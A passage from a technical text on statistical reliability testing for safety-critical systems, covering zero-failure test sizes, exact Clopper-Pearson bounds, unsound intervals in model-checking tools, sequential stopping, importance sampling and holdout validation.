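Testers should choose δ before the campaign. Suppose a tester makes 4,603 runs and plans to report "at most 0.001 with 99% confidence" after no failures and "at most 0.001 with 94% confidence" after one. A system whose failure probability is just above 0.001 would get one of these certificates in 5.6% of campaigns, more than five times the 1% error rate implied by 99% confidence.

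### Unequal prices

For small ε, the number of clean runs is close to

n ≈ ln(1/δ)/ε.

Dividing ε by ten multiplies the number of runs by ten, while dividing δ by ten adds only about 2.3/ε runs, however small δ already is. The table gives the exact numbers.

| Failure bound ε | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.0001 | δ = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 90 | 180 | 405 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 917 | 2,062 |
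| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 9,206 | 20,713 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 92,099 | 207,223 |

A tester with 4,603 clean runs could double that number either to lower the failure bound from 0.001 to 0.0005 at the same confidence, or to cut the procedure's error probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 at the same bound.

Confusing ε with δ can substantially change the number of tests needed. Collins imagines a client who wants "90% confidence on 95% reliability", meaning ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, and a statistician who answers that this takes 29 runs with no failures or 46 with one. Those figures are for 95% confidence in 90% reliability. The client needs 45 runs with no failures or 77 with one. With 29 clean runs, the confidence in 95% reliability is only 77%.

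### How small to make delta

Raising the confidence takes few extra tests, which is a good argument for setting it very high. Engineers who use the scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi introduced, often set δ to around 10⁻⁹ and then treat the bound as certain. In the scenario approach's formulas, the term for δ is added to one that grows with the number of design variables, so a tiny δ can increase the number of samples relatively little. In the zero-failure test, setting δ to 10⁻⁹ requires 4.5 times as many runs as 99% confidence.

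A tiny δ also helps a buyer who worries about what fraction of certified systems are bad. In the example of the million submitted systems, bad systems with p = 0.0011 made up 86% of those that passed the 4,603-run test. With 20,713 runs, such a system passes about once in 8 billion attempts. Almost certainly, only the 1,000 good systems would get a certificate, even though they are a small minority of those submitted.

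Another reason to keep δ well below ε is that an assessor may have to combine their doubt and the failure bound into one probability. Under the worst-case formula x + y − xy, a doubt of 0.01 and a bound of 0.001 give about 0.011, almost all of it from the doubt. The assessor's doubt is not the same as δ, but a test with a large δ rarely justifies a small doubt. Making δ a tenth of ε takes 9,206 runs for ε = 0.001.

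Even a bound with δ = 10⁻⁹ is not nearly certain to hold, because δ covers only an unlucky draw of test runs. As Bishop and colleagues point out, an assessor is never sure that the test detects every failure or that the test cases are distributed as they would be in real use, and that doubt is harder to quantify.

Undetected failures can make a false certificate much more likely. Suppose the checking program misses half of all failures. A system with p just above 0.001 then appears to fail on 1 run in 2,000, and it passes the 20,713-run test about once in 32,000 attempts instead of once in a billion. If the simulator never produces the condition that triggers the fault, the system passes however many runs the tester makes. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator has this flaw, the probability of a false certificate is up to ten million times δ. Once δ is far below the chance of such a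 flaw, more runs of the same test add little, and the money is better spent on checking the simulator and the failure log.

### Whether a good system would pass

Extra confidence has another cost, which the maker of the system bears: more good systems fail the test. A system with failure probability p passes the zero-failure test with probability (1 − p)^n, which is approximately

δ^(p/ε).

In the 4,603-run test, where ε is 0.001 and δ is 0.01, a system with p = 0.0001 is ten times better than the certificate requires but passes with probability 0.01^0.1, or about 63%. A system with p = 0.0005, twice as good as required, passes only 10% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system needs a failure probability about 44 times lower than the bound.

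A smaller δ makes a good system more likely to fail the test. In the 20,713-run test with δ = 10⁻⁹, the system with a tenth of the allowed failure probability passes only one time in eight, and the system with half the allowed failure probability passes about three times in 100,000.

Testers can improve these odds by allowing some failures. They pick a number c in advance and certify the system if at most c runs fail. The campaign has to be long enough that a system exactly at the bound has at most a δ chance of c or fewer failures:

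Σ (from i = 0 to c) C(n, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(n−i) ≤ δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this gives:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Passing chance if p = 0.0001 | Passing chance if p = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,603 | 63% | 10% |
| 1 | 6,636 | 86% | 16% |
| 2 | 8,403 | 95% | 21% |
| 5 | 13,105 | 99.8% | 36% |
| 10 | 20,140 | over 99.9% | 57% |

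Allowing one failure makes the campaign 44% longer and cuts the chance of rejecting the better system from 37% to 14%. Allowing ten failures takes about as many runs as a zero-failure test with δ = 10⁻⁹. A system with p = 0.0001 is nearly certain to pass the ten-failure test at 99% confidence, but has only a 13% chance of passing the zero-failure test, whose confidence is so high that other doubts outweigh the remaining statistical doubt. If the system is only twice as good as required, it has little better than an even chance of passing even with ten allowed failures, and the tester should either plan a much longer campaign or claim a weaker bound.

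The number of failures allowed has to be fixed before testing starts. A tester who plans 4,603 runs without failure, sees one failure and then extends the campaign to 6,636 runs has given the system two chances to pass. A system whose failure probability equals the bound would then pass with probability 1.6% instead of 1%.

Some planners fix the required success rate instead of the number of allowed failures, and *Sample Size Calculations for Binomial Distributions* (2025) explains why this can go wrong. Suppose a planner wants to show at least 90% reliability at 95% confidence, and accepts the system if at least 98% of runs succeed, rounding the required successes down. With 50 runs, the plan allows one failure and gives 96.6% confidence. With 51 runs, it allows two failures, and the confidence drops to 89.6%. It stays below 95% until there are 61 runs. A planner who picks the first n that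 works, 46 in this case, may therefore lose the guarantee by running a few extra tests. It is safer to pick an n that works and for which every larger number works too. Discarding surplus results to get back to 46 doesn't fix the problem, because the tester would have to choose which ones to discard.

Allowing failures in testing makes most sense for systems that nobody expects to repair after each failure, such as a machine-learning model that occasionally gives a bad answer. It suits reactor protection less well, because engineers correct the software after any failure, and the earlier runs did not test the corrected program.

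### What industries ask for

Nuclear safety analysts commonly use ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, which they call the 95/95 criterion. They simulate an accident such as a broken coolant pipe many times, drawing uncertain inputs such as the rate of heat transfer at random. By Wilks's method, the highest fuel temperature in 59 simulations exceeds at least 95% of possible results, with 95% confidence. The analysts then compare that temperature with the legal limit. The remaining 5% covers combinations of inputs that would give a higher temperature once the accident has happened. It is not the chance that the reactor will be damaged, because the accident may never happen and a higher temperature may still be under the limit.

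The criterion is sound, but the reported temperature is often well above the one it requires, because the highest of 59 results exceeds 98.3% of possible results on average. Analysts who want a less pessimistic figure run 93 simulations and take the second-highest result, or run 124 and take the third-highest, which exceeds 97.6% of possible results on average. These options correspond to allowing one and two failures.

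IEC 61508 has no single convention. When Bloomfield and colleagues searched the first edition of the standard, they found confidence levels scattered over several parts:

- 70% for data on hardware failure rates, and again for evidence from operating history
- 95% as an example of low effectiveness and 99.9% as an example of high effectiveness, in a table in Part 2
- 95% and 99% in examples of operating experience, in Part 7

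Part 3, which covers software, did not mention confidence. In a zero-failure test at 70% confidence, a system whose failure probability is just above the bound has about a 30% chance of passing, and the test needs only about a quarter of the runs that 99% confidence requires. Bloomfield and colleagues suggested lowering a claim by at least two safety integrity levels when it rests only on a well-run development process.

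Part 7 of the second edition, from 2010, keeps a table of necessary test histories, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce. At 99% confidence, the table runs from 460 failure-free demands for level 1, the least strict, to 460,000 for level 4. At 95%, it runs from 300 to 300,000. These numbers are for the strict end of each level. For example, the 4,600 demands for level 2 are enough to show, at 99% confidence, a failure probability no higher than 0.001, but showing only that a system meets the 0.01 limit for level 2 would take 459. The table also has an evident misprint in the hours for level 1 in continuous operation, which are fewer at 99% confidence than at 95%. The annex containing the table is only guidance.

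A third edition of IEC 61508 should be available in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Until then, the 2010 edition applies. Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the IEC still lists Part 7 as in development, with a revised annex on evidence from past use. The IEC's list of changes to Part 2, which contained the 70% figures, does not mention confidence levels.

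Experts can settle on a bound without settling on a confidence, as they did when Sizewell B was licensed in the early 1990s. When they couldn't agree on the original requirement of 1 failure in 10,000 emergencies, they reviewed the whole plant. Sizewell B also had a simpler protection system built from conventional hardware, and the review found that a stronger claim for that system made 1 in 1,000 enough for the software. The regulators accepted the new figure because of the quality of the development process and an extensive analysis of the code. The test campaign that supported it at a high confidence level came after the reactor was licensed. Showing the original figure at 99% confidence would have taken 46,050 test runs without a failure.

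Bishop and colleagues list three questions that nobody could answer at the time: how confident the assessors were in 1 in 1,000, how confident the regulator needed to be, and how far the confidence in 1 in 10,000 had fallen short. A British study group on computers in nuclear safety later discussed a remedy. British law already expects operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", and the group's members proposed a companion principle for evidence, "as confident as reasonably practicable". Operators would have to keep gathering evidence until the effort of gathering more was too great for what it added. By 2011 the authorities had not adopted the proposal, although the nuclear regulator's principles did require independent teams to check safety software and its tests. The proposal is more reasonable than it may sound, because raising the confidence takes fewer extra tests than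 tightening the bound. Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about 50% more runs for a system that will pass anyway.

### Where testing runs out

Some requirements are too strict for any test campaign to verify. Certain flight-critical systems on airliners must fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this at 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or about 525,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would need 525 years. High confidence adds relatively little to the test time, so lowering it to 50% would still leave a test of 79,000 years. Bishop and colleagues mention railway signalling applications with a requirement of one failure in a trillion hours, which would take a thousand times as long to test at the same confidence.

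In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued that testing could not establish such figures for software. In Littlewood and Strigini's Bayesian argument, someone who starts with no preference among failure rates and then sees a system work for a year without failure should give it only an even chance of working for another year. To be nearly sure that it would work for a billion hours, that person would need to have seen many billions of failure-free hours.

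Fast simulation can supply enough test hours, but it cannot reveal a failure caused by something the simulator leaves out, however many hours it runs. A million simulated copies running in real time, or a thousand running a thousand times faster, would finish 4.6 billion hours in about six months. The simulated world would have to contain every condition that occurs once in a billion hours, at the right frequency, and engineers know least about those conditions.

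Aviation certifiers do not rely on such tests. Daniels and Tudor note that DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, warns against reading a failure rate into a software level, which reflects how thoroughly developers have to check the code. In Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, the explanation for why this can still work is that the checks raise confidence that the software has no faults at all. If P is the probability that it has none, and q is the chance that faulty software fails on one flight, the chance of n flights without a failure is

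P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n.

The second term shrinks as the number of flights n grows, but the first does not depend on n. If P is 0.99, the chance of no software failure stays above 99% over all the flights that aircraft of the type will ever make, perhaps a billion.

Certifiers also want some protection in case the software does have faults. Test flights provide little, since a new aircraft type makes only about a thousand before certification. Rushby and colleagues suggest that certifiers need assurance only for the first few months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they add to the evidence for the next period, when the fleet is larger. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the software has no faults and then sees 1,000 flights without a failure. Under the worst assumption about q, the chance that the next 10,000 flights are also failure-free is at least 92.7%.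 If they are, the same bound holds for the next 110,000.

All of this depends on P, which no test measures directly. Rushby and colleagues proposed two ways to estimate it. One was to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given set of checks would ever fail because of a fault the checks should have caught. The other was to count the systems in service that never had such a failure. They acknowledged weaknesses in both. A certifier's estimate is only a judgement, and software that has never failed in service may still contain faults whose triggering conditions have not yet occurred.

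## Computing a sound bound for a fixed system

When enough runs are feasible to demonstrate the required failure probability, the bound is calculated from the number of runs, n, and the number of failures, k. This section assumes that the system was finished before the first run, that it was not changed in response to the results, and that the runs are independent draws from the stated distribution. Even under these assumptions, many common formulas, including the defaults in several widely used tools, produce false bounds more often than their confidence level allows.

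### The exact bound

Suppose 2 of 5,000 runs failed and δ is 0.01. The observed failure rate is 0.0004, but a worse system could have produced the same result by luck. A system with failure probability p = 0.001 has a 12.5% chance of failing at most twice in 5,000 runs. With p = 0.0015 the chance is 2.0%, and with p = 0.002 it is 0.3%. The exact bound is 0.00168, the value of p at which this chance falls to δ.

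In general, the bound U after k failures is the solution of

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) U^i (1 − U)^(n−i) = δ.

This is the one-sided form of the limits that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, and with k = 0 it reduces to the zero-failure formula. The left side shrinks steadily as U grows, so there is only one solution, unless every run failed, in which case the bound is 1. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, shows that the solution is also a quantile of a beta distribution, which spreadsheets and statistics packages can compute directly:

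- in R, qbeta(1 − δ, k + 1, n − k)
- in Excel, BETAINV(1 − δ, k + 1, n − k)

For the example, the call is qbeta(0.99, 3, 4998). Scholz also gives a value for checking an implementation, which is 0.01212334 for 12 failures in 1,600 runs at 95% confidence.

To prove that the procedure is sound, fix the true failure probability p. The bound is false, meaning U is below p, exactly when a system with this p had less than a δ chance of failing k times or fewer. Small values of k satisfy this condition and large ones do not. Let k* be the largest that does. The bound is false only if the campaign produces k* failures or fewer, which by the definition of k* happens with probability below δ. The argument works for every p and every n and uses no large-sample approximation. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves the corresponding lower bound on the rate at which AI agents complete their missions.

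The probability that the bound is false is usually below δ because failures come in whole numbers. If p is 0.001, n is 5,000 and δ is 1%, the bound is false only after a campaign without failures, which has probability 0.67% and gives U = 0.00092. One failure already gives U = 0.00133. The probability of a false bound approaches 1% as p decreases toward one of the values that U can take. Scholz prefers this caution for accidents and defects and regards any excess coverage as a bonus.

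He also warns about an informal estimate that some analysts use after n runs without a failure. They assume that the next run will fail and report 1/(n + 1). As an upper bound on the failure probability, that figure has only about 63% confidence, and it is about a third of the 95% bound.

### One-sided and two-sided limits

A failure bound is one-sided because nobody is harmed if the system is better than claimed. Most software reports a two-sided interval and allows each limit to be wrong with probability δ/2, so the upper limit of a 99% interval is a 99.5% bound. For 2 failures in 5,000 runs, the 99% interval is 0.00002 to 0.00185, while the one-sided 99% bound is 0.00168.

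The choice between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval can decide whether a system passes. Sizewell's 5,000 failure-free simulations support a one-sided upper bound of 0.00092 at 99% confidence, which meets the 0.001 requirement, but the two-sided 99% interval ends at 0.00106, which does not. A tester whose software offers only two-sided intervals can request a 98% interval and use its upper end as a 99% bound. Using the upper end of a 95% interval as a 95% bound gives a looser bound than necessary, because its confidence is actually 97.5%. It is worse to combine the lower and upper one-sided 95% bounds and call the result a 95% interval, because its confidence is only 90%.

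Two-sided intervals are useful for estimating p to within a margin h, for example to compare a simulation with a theoretical prediction. Some exact intervals are shorter than Clopper-Pearson. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, the Blyth-Still-Casella interval is the shortest, but its 90% interval does not always lie inside its 95% interval, which is hard to explain to a customer.

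### A simpler bound that is much looser

The Okamoto bound, which its author proved in 1959 for counts of successes and failures, needs no solver. Many people call it the Hoeffding bound, after a more general inequality for any values within known limits. Its one-sided form is

U = k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

For 2 failures in 5,000 runs with δ = 0.01, the square root is 0.0215 and U is 0.0219. This bound is sound but thirteen times the exact bound.

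The bound is loose because its margin is the same whatever the observed failure rate. The number of failures varies most from campaign to campaign when p is near one half, and the formula allows for that much variation even when the observed rate is low. The formula is still useful in proofs and for rough checks, and it is only slightly loose when p is near one half.

### Why coverage on average is not enough

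The textbook interval for a proportion, which statisticians call the Wald interval, treats the observed failure rate as normally distributed. Its one-sided upper limit is

U = r + z √(r(1 − r)/n),

where r = k/n is the observed rate and z is 2.326 for 99% confidence. The table compares it with the other two bounds for 5,000 runs and δ = 0.01.

| Failures | Exact | Hoeffding | Wald |
|---|---|---|---|
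| 0 | 0.00092 | 0.0215 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.00133 | 0.0217 | 0.00067 |
| 2 | 0.00168 | 0.0219 | 0.00106 |
| 10 | 0.0040 | 0.0235 | 0.0035 |
| 50 | 0.0138 | 0.0315 | 0.0133 |
| 2,500 | 0.517 | 0.521 | 0.516 |

The Wald limit is unreliable when failures are few, which is the case that matters most for a safety claim. After a campaign with no failures, the limit is 0, which implies that the system never fails. A system that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 61% chance of no failures in 5,000 runs, so the "99%" limit is false in at least 61% of such campaigns. If the failure probability is 0.0007, the limit is false after zero failures or one, which happens in 13.6% of campaigns. At 2,500 failures, the Wald limit is as good as the exact one.

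Other approximate intervals do better, and their defenders often judge them by their coverage averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1. A method can average 99% and still do badly in a narrow range. A tester's system has one value of p, fixed across campaigns, so good coverage at other values doesn't protect the people who rely on that system. The average also gives almost no weight to the small values that matter in safety work. Failure probabilities below 0.001 make up a thousandth of the range, so a method could be wrong for all of them and lose only 0.1 percentage points of average coverage.

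Many statisticians recommend the Wilson score interval for general use, but its lower limit is unreliable when failures are rare. Its upper limit for 2 failures in 5,000 runs is 0.00179, which is safe because it is slightly above the exact bound. After a single failure, the one-sided 99% lower limit is 0.0000275. A system with p = 0.00002 fails at least once in 9.5% of 5,000-run campaigns, so the lower limit is too high in 9.5% of them. This may not matter to someone who needs only an upper bound for a reliable system, but a user who reports the whole interval cannot rely on its confidence level.

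### What statistical model checkers do

Statistical model checking tools have to choose one of these methods for their users. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, examined which methods the tools use. They call a procedure sound only if its interval is no wider than twice the margin the user asked for and reaches the stated coverage for every possible true value, not just on average.

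According to a survey in *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024), the Wald, Wilson, Agresti-Coull, arcsine and logit intervals are unsound by this standard. With 50 runs at 90% confidence, the Wald interval's coverage falls below 90% for many values of p. The Okamoto and Clopper-Pearson intervals are sound.

Budde and colleagues also compare how many runs the methods need. For a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, Okamoto's formula requires 18,445 runs, whatever the true probability. Clopper-Pearson requires at most 9,701, the number needed when half the runs succeed. The Wald formula requires 9,604 in the same case, so a sound interval takes only 97 more runs, about 1%. They conclude that nobody should use the Okamoto bound to estimate probabilities.

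Wilson's interval with a continuity correction, an adjustment for whole-number counts, needs almost exactly as many runs as Clopper-Pearson. In a 2024 version of their paper, Budde and colleagues gave 9,700 runs for it, called it sound and recommended both methods. They withdrew the claim of soundness in the published version, because the interval's coverage falls slightly short of the stated confidence when that confidence is high and p is close to 0 or 1. Anyone who chose the method because of the earlier version should switch to Clopper-Pearson, which needs one more run in this example. The conference version's derivation of Okamoto's formula also has two inequality signs reversed, which the extended version by Budde and colleagues corrects.

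The survey covers the default methods for estimating probabilities in eleven tools. Some tools let the user fix the number of runs, and others keep running until the interval reaches a chosen margin. "Repeated" in the table means the tool recomputes an ordinary interval as runs come in and stops once the interval is narrow enough.

| Tool | Number of runs fixed | Margin fixed |
|---|---|---|
| C-SMC | Okamoto (sound) | none |
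| Cosmos | Clopper-Pearson (sound) | repeated Wald |
| FIG | Wilson | repeated Student's t |
| HYPEG | none | repeated Student's t |
| modes, before the study | Okamoto (sound) | Chen's method (unproven) |
| MultiVeStA | none | repeated Wald |
| Plasma Lab | Okamoto (sound) | Okamoto (sound) |
| PRISM | Student's t | repeated Student's t |
| SBIP | normal interval | Okamoto (sound) |
| SMC Storm | none | Chen's method (unproven) |
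| UPPAAL SMC | Clopper-Pearson (sound) | repeated Clopper-Pearson |

With a fixed number of runs, five of eight tools were sound, and three of those used the wasteful Okamoto bound. With a fixed margin, only two of ten were sound, and both used Okamoto. Student's t interval is the normal interval with a slightly larger multiplier for small samples, and it has the same weakness when the probability is near 0 or 1.

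Budde and colleagues changed their own tool, modes, which from version 3.1.281 uses Clopper-Pearson in both settings and, for a fixed margin, calculates the number of runs before it starts. UPPAAL has not made the same change. Its documentation page *Confidence Intervals* still describes a Clopper-Pearson interval applied "sequentially to determine when to stop" and says that errors should not exceed the specified level. For the default margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, the page gives at most 411 runs, compared with 738 by the Hoeffding formula, and as few as 72 when the probability is near 0. The survey describes the remaining tools as of October 2024 or earlier, so their users should check the default in the version they run.

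### Averages with rare large values

Many model-checking questions concern an average, such as the expected cost of an accident or the expected time to finish a task, rather than a probability. Budde and colleagues call these averages expected rewards. An unsound interval can fail even more badly for them than for probabilities. In one of their examples, a run yields 1,000 with probability 1 in 1,000 and nothing otherwise, so the true average is 1. With 500 runs and a nominal confidence of 95%, the normal interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time. In 61% of such 500-run samples, every run yields 0, so the interval shrinks to the single point 0.

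They also checked whether this happens in ordinary models, using 44 test cases from a public benchmark collection. Each campaign consisted of 1,000 simulations and was repeated 5,000 times at a nominal 95% confidence level.

| Method | Cases below 95% | Clearly below 95% | Worst coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal interval | 31 | 10 | 90.8% |
| Student's t | 32 | 9 | 90.2% |
| Repeated normal interval | 24 | 16 | 72.3% |
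| Hoeffding, fixed runs | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| DKW | 0 | 0 | 99.9% |

The second column counts all shortfalls, and the third counts only those too large to be due to chance. For a method that claims 95%, a worst case of 90.8% means nearly twice the permitted error rate, and 72.3% means more than five times that rate.

The sound methods need to know the largest and smallest value a run can produce. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality (DKW) limits how far the observed distribution of results can differ from the true one. To get an upper limit on the average, the tester moves a share of the results, √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), from the low end of the sample to the largest possible value and recomputes the average. For the lower limit, the tester moves the same share from the high end to the smallest possible value. In the example with 500 zeros, the share is 6.1%, and if the tester knows that no run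 can exceed 1,000, the interval runs from 0 to 61. This interval is valid but too wide to be of much use, because 500 runs give little information about an event that happens once in 1,000. In the benchmark tests, DKW intervals were on average 1.72 times narrower than Hoeffding's, and they are never wider. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses the same inequality for quantiles and for conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes.

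If no largest value is known, no method can guarantee an interval for the average from samples alone. Some models allow a limit on how much very long runs contribute, but calculating it is impractical even for a model with five states. Budde and colleagues therefore offer a sound lower limit that approaches the true average as runs accumulate. That may be enough for a reward, but a safety claim about expected harm needs an upper limit.

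### Stopping when the bound looks good

Recomputing a sound bound after every run and stopping at the first satisfactory result makes the procedure unsound. The δ of a Clopper-Pearson bound applies to one calculation, at a number of runs that the tester fixed beforehand. Each recalculation is another chance to produce a false certificate by luck.

For a system with p just above 0.001, extending the 4,603-run test to 6,636 runs after one failure raises the chance of a false certificate from 1% to 1.6%. If the tester keeps extending the test after each further failure, up to a maximum of 13,105 runs with five failures allowed, the chance is about 3%, three times the stated error. If the tester sets no maximum, the system will almost certainly be certified eventually.

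*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves a general form of this result. If δ is small enough, then for the common types of interval that contain the observed rate, including Clopper-Pearson, there are true probabilities for which at least one interval in an endless series is wrong with probability 1. Of seven earlier published methods that learn a model's transition probabilities by repeatedly sampling, computing intervals and checking whether the result is precise enough, six reused the full δ at each repetition, which invalidates their proofs of correctness.

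Stopping when the interval is narrow enough has a similar effect, though the tester is not looking for a favourable value. The interval is narrowest when nearly all runs give the same result, so a sample that is too extreme by chance ends the campaign early, before further runs can correct it. For a margin of 0.05 at 90% confidence, Budde and colleagues found that recomputing the Clopper-Pearson interval until it is narrow enough gives less than 90% coverage for some values of p.

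The simplest fix is to calculate the number of runs needed in the worst case and do exactly that many. Budde and colleagues calculate that a margin of 0.05 at 90% confidence takes 290 runs. Chen's method, which stops early and has appeared sound in every test, takes more than 290 runs for many values of p and fewer only when p is near 0 or 1. Frey's method calculates a smaller error level in advance, so that the overall error probability with repeated checking is δ. This calculation becomes very hard somewhere between 100 and 1,000 runs.

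#### Two-step plans

A tester can use part of δ on a pilot campaign and plan the main campaign from its result. Suppose the aim is a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, so δ = 0.05. The tester uses 0.01 of δ on a pilot of 1,000 runs, and 20 of them fail. The exact 99% interval then puts p below 3.5%. With the remaining 0.04, the main campaign needs only about 1,500 runs, because it has to cover only values of p in that interval. The total is 2,500 runs instead of 9,701. The plan is sound because the chance that either step goes wrong is at most 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

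#### The sequential probability ratio test

Somebody who needs only a yes or no can use a test that the statistician Abraham Wald designed for stopping early. The tester names two values: a failure probability p₁ that is too high and a lower one, p₀, that is good enough. After each run, the tester computes how much more likely the log is under p₁ than under p₀:

R = (p₁/p₀)^k × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n−k).

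The tester certifies the system when R falls to δ and rejects it when R rises to 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of rejecting a system whose failure probability is p₀ or lower. If the system's failure probability is p₁ or higher, the chance that R ever falls to δ is at most δ, however many times the tester checks R.

With p₁ = 0.001, p₀ = 0.0005 and δ = 0.01, the tester certifies after 9,204 clean runs, and each failure adds about 1,386 runs to that number. A system with p = 0.0001 typically needs around 10,700 runs. With α = 0.1, a system with p = 0.0005 needs roughly 26,000 runs on average, while a fixed plan with the same two error limits needs about 39,000. A system with p = 0.001 is usually rejected after about 13,000 runs. The test is slower than the zero-failure test for a system that never fails, but it can still certify a system after a failure.

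The values between p₀ and p₁ form the indifference region, where the test's error bounds do not apply. The region's position determines which ε the tester can claim. In the example, the region lies entirely below 0.001, so a certificate for ε = 0.001 is sound at 99% confidence. Many tools instead centre the region on the user's threshold. With a threshold of 0.001 and a half-width of 0.0005, p₁ is 0.0015. With the same δ and α, the test then certifies a system with p = 0.0011 in more than 10% of campaigns, so at 99% confidence the tester can claim only ε = 0.0015.

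#### Bounds that hold at every moment

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each run, that all contain the true failure probability with joint probability at least 1 − δ. The tester can therefore check the results at any time and stop for any reason, and the guarantee still holds.

The most direct construction divides δ among a planned series of looks. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, a tester could plan two looks with 0.005 each, certifying the system after 5,296 runs without a failure or after about 7,430 runs with at most one. The chance of a false certificate over both looks is at most 1%. For an unlimited series, the shares must add up to at most δ. Kueffner and colleagues show that if the looks are equally spaced and each share is a fixed fraction of the one before, the confidence intervals never shrink to a point, however many runs the tester makes. Shares that decline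 more slowly, with looks spaced increasingly far apart, work much better.

A second construction treats the test as a series of bets, so looks at the data need not be planned in advance. To test whether p equals some value q, a gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on each run at odds that would be fair if p were q. If p is q, the gambler cannot expect to profit, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever holding 1/δ units is at most δ. The tester rules out q if the gambler's capital reaches 1/δ, and the values not yet ruled out form the interval. Wald's test works on the same principle but fixes the alternative in advance, while here the gambler uses the earlier runs to choose each bet.

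One of the betting schemes that Kueffner and colleagues analyse starts by treating all values of p as equally plausible. After n runs with k failures, the capital is

1 / ((n + 1) C(n, k) q^k (1 − q)^(n−k)).

With δ = 0.01, 2 failures in 5,000 runs give an upper limit of 0.0036, about twice the exact bound of 0.00168. After 5,000 runs without a failure, the limit is 0.0026 instead of 0.00092. These limits are looser because they remain valid whenever the tester stops. A tester who knows how many runs the budget allows should use the exact bound instead, but the looser limits are useful when the number of runs needed is hard to predict. In experiments on learned models, Kueffner and colleagues needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best tool, partly because of these intervals and partly because their algorithm chooses better where to sample.

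### Estimating rare failures by importance sampling

If failures are very rare, testers sometimes use importance sampling, which draws runs from a different distribution in which failures are more common. Each failure is weighted by the probability of that run in real use divided by its probability in the test. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, but the exact binomial bound no longer applies, because failures now have different weights instead of all counting as one.

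Suppose a valve sticks in 1 run out of 10,000, and the testers simulate a stuck valve in half of their 5,000 runs. A failure with a stuck valve then has weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and a failure with a working valve has weight of about 2. If two runs fail, both with a stuck valve, the estimated failure probability is 0.00000008, and the normal approximation gives a 99% upper limit of about 0.0000002.

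That limit does not account for failures that the campaign happened not to sample. About 2,500 runs had a working valve, and none failed. For failures with a working valve, the zero-failure formula therefore gives a bound of only 0.0018, nearly 9,000 times the reported limit. If such failures occur in 1 run in 10,000, the campaign has a 78% chance of missing them all, and the reported limit is then too low by a factor of about 500. The probability that the limit is wrong can therefore be far above the stated δ, for the same reason that the normal interval failed in the example with the rare large reward.

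Budde and colleagues note that the weights in rare-event simulation may lie between 0 and 1 or have no upper limit, depending on the method. If the tester knows the largest possible weight, Hoeffding's inequality or DKW gives a sound bound, although a large maximum makes it loose. With a maximum of 2, Hoeffding's bound in the valve example is 0.043. To claim a much lower bound, the testers need either many more runs with a working valve or an engineering argument that the system cannot fail while the valve works. The δ does not cover an error in that argument.

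## Guarantees when the same samples shape the system or the safe region

The exact bound applies only if the developers finished the system before its first test run. In practice, they often tune a controller until every simulated run succeeds, or set an alarm threshold at the worst reading so far, and then cite the same runs as evidence. They can still get a two-level guarantee if they keep fresh runs for the final test or use a formula that accounts for the tuning.

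### Why a clean record stops counting

Suppose engineers simulate a drone 4,603 times and record where each flight ends. They want a region that will contain the next endpoint with probability at least 99.9%. They draw a tiny circle around each recorded endpoint and use the circles together as the safe region. No recorded flight ended outside this region, so the zero-failure formula gives a failure bound of 0.001 at 99% confidence, but the next flight will almost certainly end outside every circle.

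The proof of the formula assumes a fixed failure probability p and computes the probability of observing no failures. In the drone example, p depends on the data because the engineers chose the region after seeing the endpoints. They would have observed no failures whatever the endpoints were, so the absence of failures is no evidence about p.

Choosing among many finished designs causes the same problem more gradually, because each bad design gets a chance to pass every test by luck, as in the search that tested one control policy after another. The harm depends on how much freedom the developer has to fit the data. That freedom is unlimited with one circle per endpoint, but so small with a single adjustable threshold that the zero-failure formula still holds.

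### Holdout: fresh runs for the frozen design

The holdout method has four steps:

1. Draw some runs and use them to build or tune the design in any way.
2. Freeze the design.
3. Draw fresh runs from the stated distribution and count the failures k.
4. Calculate the exact binomial bound from the fresh runs alone, as for any fixed system.

Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) calls the result the test set bound and argues that researchers should use it to report how well their classifiers work. The bound needs no assumption about the tuning. It holds for every design that could come out of step 1, so it also holds when both the building runs and the fresh runs are random.

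Holdout requires extra runs, so the tester has to divide the available runs. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, tried different splits of 3,000 simulations on models of the Duffing oscillator, which can behave chaotically, and a small four-rotor drone. For each model, they estimated a reachable set, the region of states where the system can end up, and bounded the chance that a new run ends outside it, with δ set to 10⁻⁹.

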